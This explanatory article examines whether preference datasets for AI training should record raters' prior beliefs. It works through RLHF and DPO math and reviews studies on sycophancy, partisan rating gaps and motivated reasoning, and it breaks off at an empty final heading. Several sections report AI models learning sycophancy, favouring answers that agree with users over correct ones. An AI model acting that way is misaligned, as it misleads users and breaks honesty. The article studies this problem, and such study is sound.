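# Recording Raters' Prior Beliefs in Preference Datasets for AI Training

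## Preference labels and what they leave out

A preference label records which of two or more AI responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies that build AI assistants collect large numbers of these labels and use them to adjust a language model after its initial training on text, so that the assistant gives the kind of answer people chose. The people who supply the labels are raters (also called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers), and a collection of prompts, responses and labels is a preference dataset.

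A rater may pick a response because it is accurate or clear, or because it agrees with what the rater already believed. The label is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the label alone why the rater chose the response. People who build preference datasets therefore have to decide whether to ask raters about their prior beliefs and keep the answers alongside the labels.

### From a choice to a trained assistant

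Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual set-up. A rater sees a prompt, or holds a conversation with a model, and then compares two candidate replies. Many interfaces offer a scale, such as a five-point one on which 1 means that A is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means that B is much better. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that had no option for a tie, but its developers reduced each rating to A or B before training, as others do. The label is also only comparative, so when both replies are wrong, it records only which one the rater found less bad.

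Developers commonly buy preference labels from data vendors. A small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches. Companies also collect preferences from their users, by showing them two replies side by side or by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single reply.

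The older way of training on the labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a second neural network that scores a response to a prompt, until the responses that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The assistant then generates its own responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

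Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Each response has a quality score q, and the log-odds that a rater prefers A to B equal the difference between the scores:

ln [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ] = q(A) − q(B)

When the scores are equal, the labels split evenly. If A's score is higher by 1, A gets about 73% of the labels, and if it is higher by 2, A gets 88%.

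Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning step of RLHF maximises the expected score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from a reference model, which is normally the assistant as it was before this stage. The exact solution is to multiply each response's probability under the reference model by e^(q/β), where q is the response's score, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this solution gives the score of a response in terms of how much more likely the trained assistant is to produce it than the reference model is. When this expression is substituted into the Bradley-Terry formula, the rescaling factor cancels because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. Developers can then train the assistant directly on the labels, raising the probability of each chosen response relative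 to the rejected one.

RLHF and DPO both assume that each comparison is what *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) calls a "noisy but unbiased measurement" of the gap in quality between two responses. If some raters misread one response and others misread the other, their mistakes cancel as labels accumulate, so noise does little harm in a large dataset. But a leaning that most raters share does not cancel, however many labels a developer buys, and training treats it as quality.

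Ferrara and colleagues propose a version of DPO that adjusts for such leanings, and they also measured how much ordinary DPO amplifies them. They added signatures with gender-coded and race-coded first names to the responses in a public dataset, then simulated sixty raters who leaned toward certain names. The average leaning was about 1 on the log-odds scale, so if two responses were otherwise equal, a typical simulated rater would pick the one with the favoured signature 73% of the time. A model that had used the signatures equally often before DPO used the favoured one with 96% probability afterwards.

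Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether raters have a preference to report at all. Survey researchers have found since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and that they often form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that assuming raters have preferences works reasonably well when one response is plainly better. They doubt the assumption for abstract and value-laden judgments, where a rater's beliefs are also most likely to matter.

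### Two ways to get 70%

Suppose a prompt asks about a disputed claim. Response A supports the claim and response B disputes it, but they are similar in length, tone and polish. Of the raters who believed the claim before they saw either response, 80% prefer A, compared with 40% of those who did not.

If a dataset doesn't record raters' beliefs, it shows only the combined share of labels for A, not the separate shares for believers (80%) and other raters (40%). The combined share depends on the proportion of believers in the pool. For the same responses, it is 70% if three-quarters of the raters are believers (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%), 60% if half are, and 50% if one-quarter are.

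Now take another pair of responses, where raters' beliefs make no difference and 70% again prefer A, this time because it is better written. The Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs the same quality gap, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap reflects the writing in this pair, but in the pair on the disputed claim it reflects A's stance (the side the response takes) and how the raters were recruited. A reward model fitted to the labels will score the stance as if it were quality.

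Training can also push the assistant well past 70%. In the exact solution above, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.85/β), which is a factor of nearly 4,800 at the common setting of β = 0.1. Real training does not reach the exact solution, but it moves in the same direction, so an assistant that used to argue either side would come to support the claim almost every time because 70% of one pool of raters did.

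Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help. Ferrara and colleagues prove in general that if every rater leans a little more toward some attribute of the responses, and that attribute contributes correspondingly less to true quality, the probability of every label stays the same.

### Beliefs, ideology and bias

A prior belief is what a rater thought about a specific claim or issue before seeing the responses. Ideology is a general political position, which surveys usually reduce to one answer on a left-right or liberal-conservative scale. Demographic group (age, sex, nationality and so on) is even less directly related to the claim. Both may help to predict a belief, but neither is a substitute for recording it. Someone on the left may favour nuclear power, and a 34-year-old woman from Leeds could be for or against it. Even if a dataset lists every rater's age, country and party,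 each group could still contain both believers and non-believers.

The belief effect is the change in a rater's chance of preferring a response when its stance matches the rater's prior belief. In the example, this is the 40-percentage-point difference between believers and non-believers. The term does not imply that either group made an error. If the claim is true and the believers know the evidence for it, they may prefer A for a good reason, and the non-believers who chose B may be wrong. Belief-confirmation bias is the part of the belief effect that counts as an error by some stated standard, so it cannot be identified without one.

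Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) traced the habit partly to human preference data, in which responses that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred. A belief effect among raters can teach a model this habit. When raters write their own prompts and reveal their opinions in them, the rater is also the user, so labels that reward agreement train the model to agree with whoever is speaking. For this reason, Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses.

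In the example above, the prompt doesn't reveal anyone's opinion, so the assistant can't learn to match the user's view. It learns instead to support the claim for everyone, including users who reject it. A sycophancy test checks whether answers shift with the user's stated view, so it could miss this.

The proposal is to record what each rater believed before labeling responses on disputed matters, and to store that belief with the label. The main argument for it is that the 70% could then be broken down into its 80% and 40%, so a developer could see how much a result depends on who is in the pool and, given some further assumptions, correct for it. The main argument against it is that asking raters about their beliefs takes time and money, may affect the judgments that follow, and leaves a company with a record of people's political and religious opinions.

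### How much human labels still matter

The effort of recording raters' prior beliefs would be hard to justify if AI training no longer used human labels, and AI models do now supply much of the feedback that once came from raters. In some pipelines, a language model compares the two responses and issues the label, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI, where the model follows a written list of principles. In others, an AI judge marks each response against a rubric, a checklist of criteria for that prompt. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference labels as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains where answers can't be checked automatically.

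Much of the shift is due to price. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI label costs less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of data at equal budgets. They trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on either human-labelled examples, at an estimated $1.30 each, or synthetic ones, at one to two cents. Another AI model then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. Models trained on as little as $200 to $400 of synthetic data had high win rates. A budget of $1,000 covered only 769 human-labelled examples, and models trained on that many from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset performed about as they had before training.

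With 10,000 examples, which cost $13,000, the human data overtook the best synthetic result on general helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summarising Reddit posts. These results are strong evidence for a small laboratory deciding how to spend its money. They are less relevant to raters' beliefs, since neither task centres on disputed claims and an AI judge made the final evaluation.

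The largest developers still buy human labels. According to Lambert, they treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI labels used for the latest models. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Anthropic researchers, write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training", the stage after the initial training on text, even though synthetic data now plays a large part too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process.

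Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the data used in post-training. Neither gives an amount. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions synthetic data from the company's earlier models and data that OpenAI and its vendors create, but has no separate entry for preference labels. Public documents therefore show that at least two of the leading developers still use human labels, but not how much of an assistant's behaviour depends on them.

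Human labels also affect assistants indirectly, because developers often train AI judges on them. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) presents a method in which one model writes rubrics and another, the judge, scores responses against them. The method uses ordinary preference datasets for training and rewards the judge for ranking responses in the same order as human raters did. If the raters' beliefs influenced that order as well as the quality of the responses, the judge can learn both, and it may then score far more responses than the raters saw.

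Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, while synthetic data are low in noise and high in bias. This is plausible for qualities such as clarity, where raters' mistakes are mostly independent of one another, but it is a poor guide to disputed claims. If three-quarters of the raters believe a claim, their shared belief biases the human labels. An AI judge trained on those labels can reproduce the bias with less of the noise that might have made a developer suspicious.

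## Evidence that raters' beliefs change their labels

The 80% and 40% in the earlier example are made up. To measure the real shares, a researcher would ask raters what they think of a claim, show them two responses that differ only in which side they take, and compare believers' labels with everyone else's. Published studies come close to this design, but each leaves something out. Some use real preference labels but have only guesses about what the raters believed. Others record the raters' politics but not their views on the specific claim. Most of the studies that asked for opinions first then had people rate a whole conversation instead of choosing between two responses.

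### Guessing beliefs from the conversation

Much of the discussion goes back to 2023, when researchers at Anthropic looked for causes of sycophancy in hh-rlhf, a public dataset of the company's early preference labels. They randomly drew 15,000 pairs of responses from the dataset's helpfulness portion. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then compared the responses in each pair on about two dozen features, such as truthfulness, politeness and humor. Two of the features were how well a response agreed with the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" the user had stated and how well it agreed with those the user had only implied.

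The researchers fitted a logistic regression to find out how much each feature counted. It has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, except that a weighted sum of features replaces the difference in quality scores:

ln [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ] = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they have equal amounts. Each α is the weight of that feature. The Bayesian method started with a prior that every weight was close to zero, so a large weight needed support from many labels. The fitted formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the labels held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, correctly predicted about 72%.

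Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of preference, though not the best in every version of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. The effect of matching views was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56% when the responses were otherwise equal. On the log-odds scale, 56% is a gap of 0.24, about a quarter of the leaning that Ferrara and colleagues gave their simulated raters. In the exact solution for DPO with β = 0.1, that gap would still multiply the odds of the agreeing response by about 11.

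GPT-4 inferred the user's views from the text in this analysis, and no rater reported a belief. In hh-rlhf, the people who chatted with the model also labelled its replies, so some of those views were the rater's own. But raters can invent a character when they write a prompt, and many prompts reveal no opinion. The agreement questions also covered preferences as well as beliefs. For example, if a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, a lentil curry agrees with that preference better than a steak does. Some of the effect probably comes from raters rewarding a response for doing what they asked, and the regression cannot separate that from agreement on a disputed claim.

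The same researchers ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they prepared a response that agreed persuasively with the user and another that corrected them and explained why. Five raters without internet access judged each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human labels, scored the agreeing response higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

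The raters in this test had not written the prompts, so the agreeing response did not flatter them. But the researchers didn't ask the raters whether they shared the misconception. A rater who chose the response saying the sun is yellow may have already believed it. Or the rater may have had no view and found the response convincing, since it explained at some length that NASA's cameras use filters that make the sun look white. Only the first case is a belief effect, and the researchers could have distinguished the two by asking raters one question beforehand.

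### Raters whose politics are known

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked people to rate social media posts for toxicity and to report their politics and their attitudes to race and free speech. In one of their two studies, 641 raters judged the same 15 posts. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

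Because those two results go in opposite directions, the raters' beliefs seem to have changed the gap between items, which simple leniency would not do. A rater who is simply lenient gives every item a lower toxicity score, and the leniency cancels out when the same rater compares two items. Beliefs can change a preference label only if they change the gap between the two items. However, the raters were judging posts written by people, and the raters' attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else associated with those attitudes might explain the pattern.

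The closest equivalent study of AI responses has data on raters' politics but not on their attitudes to particular issues. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 raters from the United States and Germany. Each rater judged five responses on five dimensions (toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness), for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, and the responses came from an open model without safety filtering so that raters would see some bad ones.

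Conservatives rated the responses higher than liberals did on sensitivity and emotional awareness, after controlling for country, gender, age and ethnicity. Political orientation made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, stereotypical bias or helpfulness. The abstract gives the difference in emotional awareness as 27.9%, but the results section gives 27.9% for sensitivity and 27% for emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues' 2026 conference version has the same mismatch. The results section is more likely to be right, since it reports both dimensions side by side.

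Percentages like these normally describe odds in this type of regression. If they do here, a response with a 50% chance of being rated above a given point on the scale by a liberal would have about a 56% chance with a conservative. The evidence for emotional awareness is also weaker than for sensitivity. It is significant only at the 5% level, and testing five background variables on five dimensions would produce about one result of that strength by chance.

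We can't easily infer preference labels from these ratings, because raters saw one response at a time and the data do not record which side a response took on any issue. Conservatives may have found the conservative-sounding responses more sensitive, which would change which of two responses they preferred. Or they may have given slightly higher marks to every response, which would leave their preferences the same.

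Raters who shared the same politics still often disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Two liberals may have disagreed because of carelessness or because they held different views about gender that the word "liberal" doesn't capture.

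Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models with DPO, once on liberals' ratings and once on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. The models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher in a comparison that centred on emotional awareness, so the choice of raters affected the trained models. It is less clear whether liberals' ratings made the models more emotionally aware, because GPT-4o mini did the scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if its standard for emotional awareness is closer to the liberal raters' than to the conservatives', that alone could produce a gap of this size.

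### Where Democrats and Republicans agree

A belief effect should be easiest to find on political questions. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 such questions to 24 language models from eight companies. They showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans whose party they knew, and collected 180,126 assessments of which way the answers leaned. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) opens by reporting that Democrats and Republicans both judged nearly all the models to lean toward Democratic views.

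*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, members of both parties saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning. The parties differed mainly in degree, with Republicans seeing a stronger slant. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Democrats mostly didn't find these answers balanced, which suggests that people don't simply describe whatever they agree with as neutral.

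Judging an answer's slant is different from stating a preference, though, since a Democrat can notice that an answer leans left and like it more for that reason. Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* covers a repeat of the study in late summer 2025, in which respondents rated the quality of answers. Those ratings are closer to what a preference label records. Consistent with a belief effect, Republicans rated Republican-leaning answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-leaning ones. But all three groups rated answers without a slant much higher than answers that leaned their own way.

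That last result may be circular. If the same people judged both slant and quality, those who liked an answer may have called it unslanted because they agreed with it. The original study has a better test, because the researchers also changed the answers. Harrison reports that when they instructed models to take a neutral stance, users found the answers less biased and rated them higher in quality. This suggests that many people want balance on political questions, whatever their party.

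How much raters' beliefs affect the labels in a preference dataset therefore depends on which responses they see. If one response argues for one side and the other presents both, raters from either party will often pick the balanced one. Their beliefs can affect their choices more when each response argues for a different side.

### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

All the findings about politics so far compare people who also differ in many other ways. Experiments can, in effect, hold the people constant and vary how much an AI agrees with them. In the largest set, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). Participants consistently preferred chatbots that validated their views to chatbots that challenged them. They also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones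 as highly biased, which is a reason to take the circularity in the slant ratings seriously.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it, then discussed it with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the participant's perspective, told it to question that perspective, or gave it no instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs instead. Afterwards, participants rated their attitudes again. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

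The third experiment, with 1,183 people, bears most directly on preference labels because it separated the supporting facts and the validation that agreement usually combines. Some chatbots presented facts for or against the participant's view, while others validated it or disagreed with it without giving facts. Attitudes became more extreme because of the one-sided facts, but enjoyment depended on validation. A rater who picks the more enjoyable reply may therefore be responding more to feeling approved of than to the position the reply takes.

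Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. When people could choose between styles of response, a majority chose the sycophantic style because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide the clearest numbers. Their 200 American participants first gave their opinions on three proposals, and said how confident they were: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each participant then discussed all three with one of four randomly assigned versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be more sycophantic and one to be less sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

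Participants rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. Their average trust ratings were 3.73 and 4.26. Naveed and Fain also tested the four versions on a separate set of opinion questions, where a score of 50% would mean no tendency to side with the user. The accuracy-first version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, the version without instructions 71.7%, and the most sycophantic version 89.5%. Participants seem to have marked the model down for agreeing with them less than usual, but making it more sycophantic than usual did not raise its ratings.

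A chatbot instructed to point out problems in a user's reasoning differs from the other chatbots in tone as well as stance, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether participants disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. Sun and Wang varied the two separately in an experiment on opinions about autonomous vehicles. Their chatbot either moved toward the participant's opinion or kept its own, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, people could often sense when a chatbot was trying too hard to please them, so agreement is not always an advantage.

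In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with chatbots that were either more or less sycophantic, and the vast majority could not tell the difference. One participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had blamed overfitting (when a model fits its training examples too closely) and the participant still thought that was not the problem. Here a belief affected a rating on a question that was not political. Because most participants did not notice the sycophancy, the study also suggests that asking raters afterwards whether their opinions influenced them would not reveal much.

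The experiments are limited as evidence about preference datasets because the participants told the chatbot what they thought, and it agreed or disagreed with them personally. The same is true of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whose 2,405 participants trusted an AI more when it took their side in a conflict with another person. Raters who write their own prompts are in the same position, but a rater who compares two replies to a stranger's question receives no personal approval, so the effect may well be smaller.

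Beliefs about the model can also change ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 participants each used one of six language models, and their ratings reflected what they expected of the model more than how it performed. A company can remove most of this influence by not telling raters which model wrote which response, but it can't hide a response's stance in the same way, because the stance is part of what raters have to read.

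### First answers on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people thought about each claim before an AI argued about it. The study surveyed 650 people and selected 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. They judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Participants first answered true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In some sessions they then questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer. In others they watched two AI debaters argue for opposite answers and could question both. They answered again at the end of each session.

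Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate makes people more accurate. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Their published figures can also be rearranged to show how much a participant's first answer mattered. The researchers chose the adviser's side at random, so chance determined whether it matched the participant's first answer. The table gives the share of sessions in which the participant ended up on the adviser's side.

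| | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser matched the first answer | 90% | 81% | 86% |
| Adviser opposed the first answer | 75% | 51% | 60% |

Participants sided with the adviser 26 or 27 percentage points more often when it had argued for what they already thought. The gap was about 15 points when the adviser was right and 30 when it was wrong. Those two figures are less reliable than the overall one, because participants' initial answers were probably right more often on the easier claims.

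Debates resemble preference labeling more closely, since the participant hears two opposing cases and picks one. The published rates imply that participants whose first answer was correct finished with the correct answer in about 85% of debates, compared with about 45% for those whose first answer was wrong. This 40-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of belief, because first answers weren't assigned at random. Participants who started with the correct answer may have known more about the claim, or the claim may have been easier.

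The broad label of "mainstream" or "skeptical" predicted much less. Before the debates, mainstream participants were right 64.2% of the time and skeptical ones 62.0%. After the debates, the mainstream group's odds of a correct answer were 1.10 times as high as the skeptical group's (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.71). With a single adviser, they were 0.70 times as high (interval 0.42 to 1.10). Neither difference is statistically significant, but with 68 people the intervals are wide enough to include sizeable gaps in either direction. Similar accuracy in the two groups is also compatible with a strong effect of beliefs about the specific claim, because someone can trust vaccines and masks in general and still be wrong about cloth masks.

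These figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary preference labels. Participants gave an initial answer about eleven minutes before their final one, and some may have stuck to it to be consistent. They were also judging whether a claim was true, while a rater can prefer a clear, well-sourced response without accepting its conclusion. Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims only with AI judges, so the results for people cover only COVID-19 claims.

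### The effect on ordinary prompts

Most prompts that raters see do not raise a disputed claim. A request for help with a spreadsheet formula, for example, usually involves no prior belief for a response to match. Two of the results above suggest that the effect on general helpfulness is small. Agreement with the user's views was worth at most about 6 points in Anthropic's conversations, even counting requests such as those for vegetarian recipes. Ali and colleagues found no significant political difference in ratings of helpfulness, even with prompts about gender, where one might expect a difference. Both results are correlations, and the second could have missed a small difference.

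Raters' beliefs can have a small effect on average and still have a large effect on a few pairs. Suppose that one pair in fifty depends on a disputed claim, and that believers and non-believers differ by 40 points on those pairs and not at all on the rest. The average difference across the dataset is then 0.8 points, which an analyst could easily dismiss as noise. But the 40-point difference would be enough to decide which side most labels favoured on the disputed pairs, and an assistant learns from those pairs how to answer questions about the death penalty or vaccines.

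In those harder cases, randomised comparisons show that people give better ratings to a chatbot that sides with them, and accept an adviser's conclusion more often when they already held it. None of the researchers asked raters for their beliefs and then randomised the stance of one response in an otherwise matched pair. It is still reasonable to expect raters' beliefs to affect their preference labels on disputed claims. The COVID-19 figures suggest that the effect could be tens of percentage points, but these studies do not establish its size.

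## When a belief effect is an error

A developer who found that believers and non-believers differ by 40 percentage points on a disputed pair of responses could not tell from the gap alone whose labels to change. To decide how much of the gap is belief-confirmation bias, the developer needs a standard for what the labels should have been, and that standard depends on what the prompt asks.

### Biased assimilation

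Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied something close to the belief effect, which they call biased assimilation. People accept evidence for their own view at face value and look for faults in evidence against it. Lord, Ross and Lepper describe the best-known experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They recruited 48 students, half firmly in favor of capital punishment and half firmly against it. Each student read about and rated two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. The researchers varied which method was paired with which result, so the methods could not explain the ratings.

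The students rated how well each study had been conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. Each group in effect compared two documents on opposite sides of a question, much as a rater compares two AI responses, and preferred the one on its own side.

Lord and colleagues also reported that the students' attitudes became more extreme after they had read both studies. Kuhn and Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that such polarization is real but infrequent. Whether attitudes polarize matters less here, because an assistant learns from raters' judgments of the responses, not from their later opinions.

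*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker. A rater who did this could give a sincere and accurate reason for a label. The flaws in the rejected response might be real, but the rater would not have looked as hard for flaws in the other one.

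Taber and Lodge (2006) asked people to judge ordinary arguments for and against public policies, and found more bias among those who knew more about politics. If that is right, hiring better-informed raters would not remove the bias. But the opposing arguments differed in content as well as in conclusion, so a participant could have preferred one of them on its merits. Most real pairs of AI responses have the same drawback, because a response in favour of gun control, for example, will usually cite different facts from a response against it.

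For that reason, Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018) left Taber and Lodge's study out of their meta-analysis, *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*. They kept only experiments in which people judged nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics, such as the same welfare policy backed by either Democrats or Republicans. Across the remaining 51 experiments, with 18,815 American participants, the average correlation between a political match and a favourable judgment was 0.245. If half the participants see each version, this corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation, and a random rating of the matching version would be more favourable than a random rating of the other about 64% of the time.

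The average correlation was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Correlations in individual experiments ranged from almost zero to 0.70. The nine unpublished experiments averaged 0.14, about half the average for the published ones.

### Honest raters who disagree

Critics of this research doubt that it measures bias. Baron and Jost argue in *False Equivalence* (2019), a commentary on the meta-analysis, that it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs". In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) explain why the usual experiments cannot distinguish political bias from this use of prior beliefs. When a researcher switches a study's conclusion so that it conflicts with someone's politics, it also conflicts with whatever that person already knows about the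 subject, and either conflict could lower the rating.

The objection applies to preference labels. Suppose response A asserts a claim, response B denies it, and the two are otherwise equally good. If two raters both try to pick the more accurate response, one who is 90% sure of the claim will choose A and one who is only 20% sure will choose B. The belief effect is as large as it can be, even though each rater chose the response they thought more likely to be correct.

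Good evidence in the responses narrows the disagreement but may not end it. Say B contains a finding that is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, each rater should divide the odds of the claim by three. The first rater's confidence falls from 90% to 75%, and the second rater's from 20% to about 8%. Both have responded to the evidence as they should, and they still choose different responses.

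Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that this defence covers what people conclude but not how they rate the evidence. Bayes' rule combines a prior belief with the strength of new evidence, but it doesn't supply that strength. Someone who judges the strength by whether the evidence agrees with the prior will never meet a good reason to change their mind. Ditto and colleagues had therefore included only experiments in which people judged the information itself, not those that measured only general attitudes afterwards. They also pointed to cases that are hard to explain as honest inference, such as one in which people accepted an ambiguous ballot mark as a valid vote for their own candidate but rejected the same mark when it was for the opponent.

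This is convincing when people can see everything they need to judge the evidence, as with the ballot, but less so when they have to take a source on trust. Suppose half of all responses come from a model that has checked its facts and is always right, and half from a model that guesses and is right half the time. The rater who is 90% sure of the claim should put the chance that a response came from the careful model at 64% if it asserts the claim and 17% if it denies it. For the rater who is 20% sure, the figures are 29% and 62%. So even a rating of how well researched a response seems can rationally depend on prior belief. Raters who can't check a response's sources are often in this position.

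Ditto and colleagues accept that no experiment of this kind can completely rule out a rational explanation, because researchers have to change some information to change what people want to believe.

Ratings and beliefs can also move in different directions. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, describe a 1987 experiment in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking the habit to a disease in women. They rated the research more harshly than other participants did, but substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A rater could similarly learn something from a response and still give it a low rating, and the dataset would contain only the rating.

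### Separating wishes from expectations

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as people being more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach. The honest raters above did not do this, because they chose what they expected to be true, whether or not they liked it. To tell motivated reasoning from the honest use of prior beliefs, an experimenter has to know what each person expected and how much the new information should have changed that expectation.

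In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues did this by fixing the strength of the evidence. They asked 501 Americans how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be correct two-thirds of the time. Someone who started at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75% by Bayes' rule, so the researchers could compare each person's later answer with the Bayesian one. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little sign that they were more politically biased. This is more encouraging about skilled raters than Taber and Lodge's result. But the method needs evidence of known reliability, and nobody knows in advance exactly how likely an argument in an AI response is to be right.

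*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) avoided that difficulty by using information that should not have changed anyone's mind. About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions. One question gave the US murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to give a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher than their figure, or that it was lower. They had to judge whether the message came from True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong.

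A person who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess has no reason to trust one message more than the other. But participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News. On the murder question, for example, Thaler expected Republicans to prefer "higher" and Democrats "lower". The gap was significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. It appeared again when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later. Ratings for messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between.

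Participants were doing more than expressing support for their party. The half who could revise their own estimates were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. They also had a reason to be accurate, since better answers raised their chance of a $10 bonus.

A preference task could borrow this design. A rater would first estimate a figure, such as the change in employment after a rise in the minimum wage, choosing a value that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The rater would then choose between two responses, one stating that the real figure is higher and the other that it is lower. The responses would have to match in wording and tone and include no evidence or argument, since either could give a rational rater a reason to choose one. If raters tended to pick the response that suited their politics, their expectations about the figure could not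 explain that preference.

These conditions make the design more useful for occasionally testing a pool of raters than for collecting ordinary labels. It works only for questions with numerical answers, and because the responses depend on each rater's estimate, a developer could not easily collect several labels for the same pair. The test also detects only bias toward what raters want to be true. It would miss raters who cling to what they already think, regardless of what they want, because neither response matches their estimate.

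### Facts and open questions

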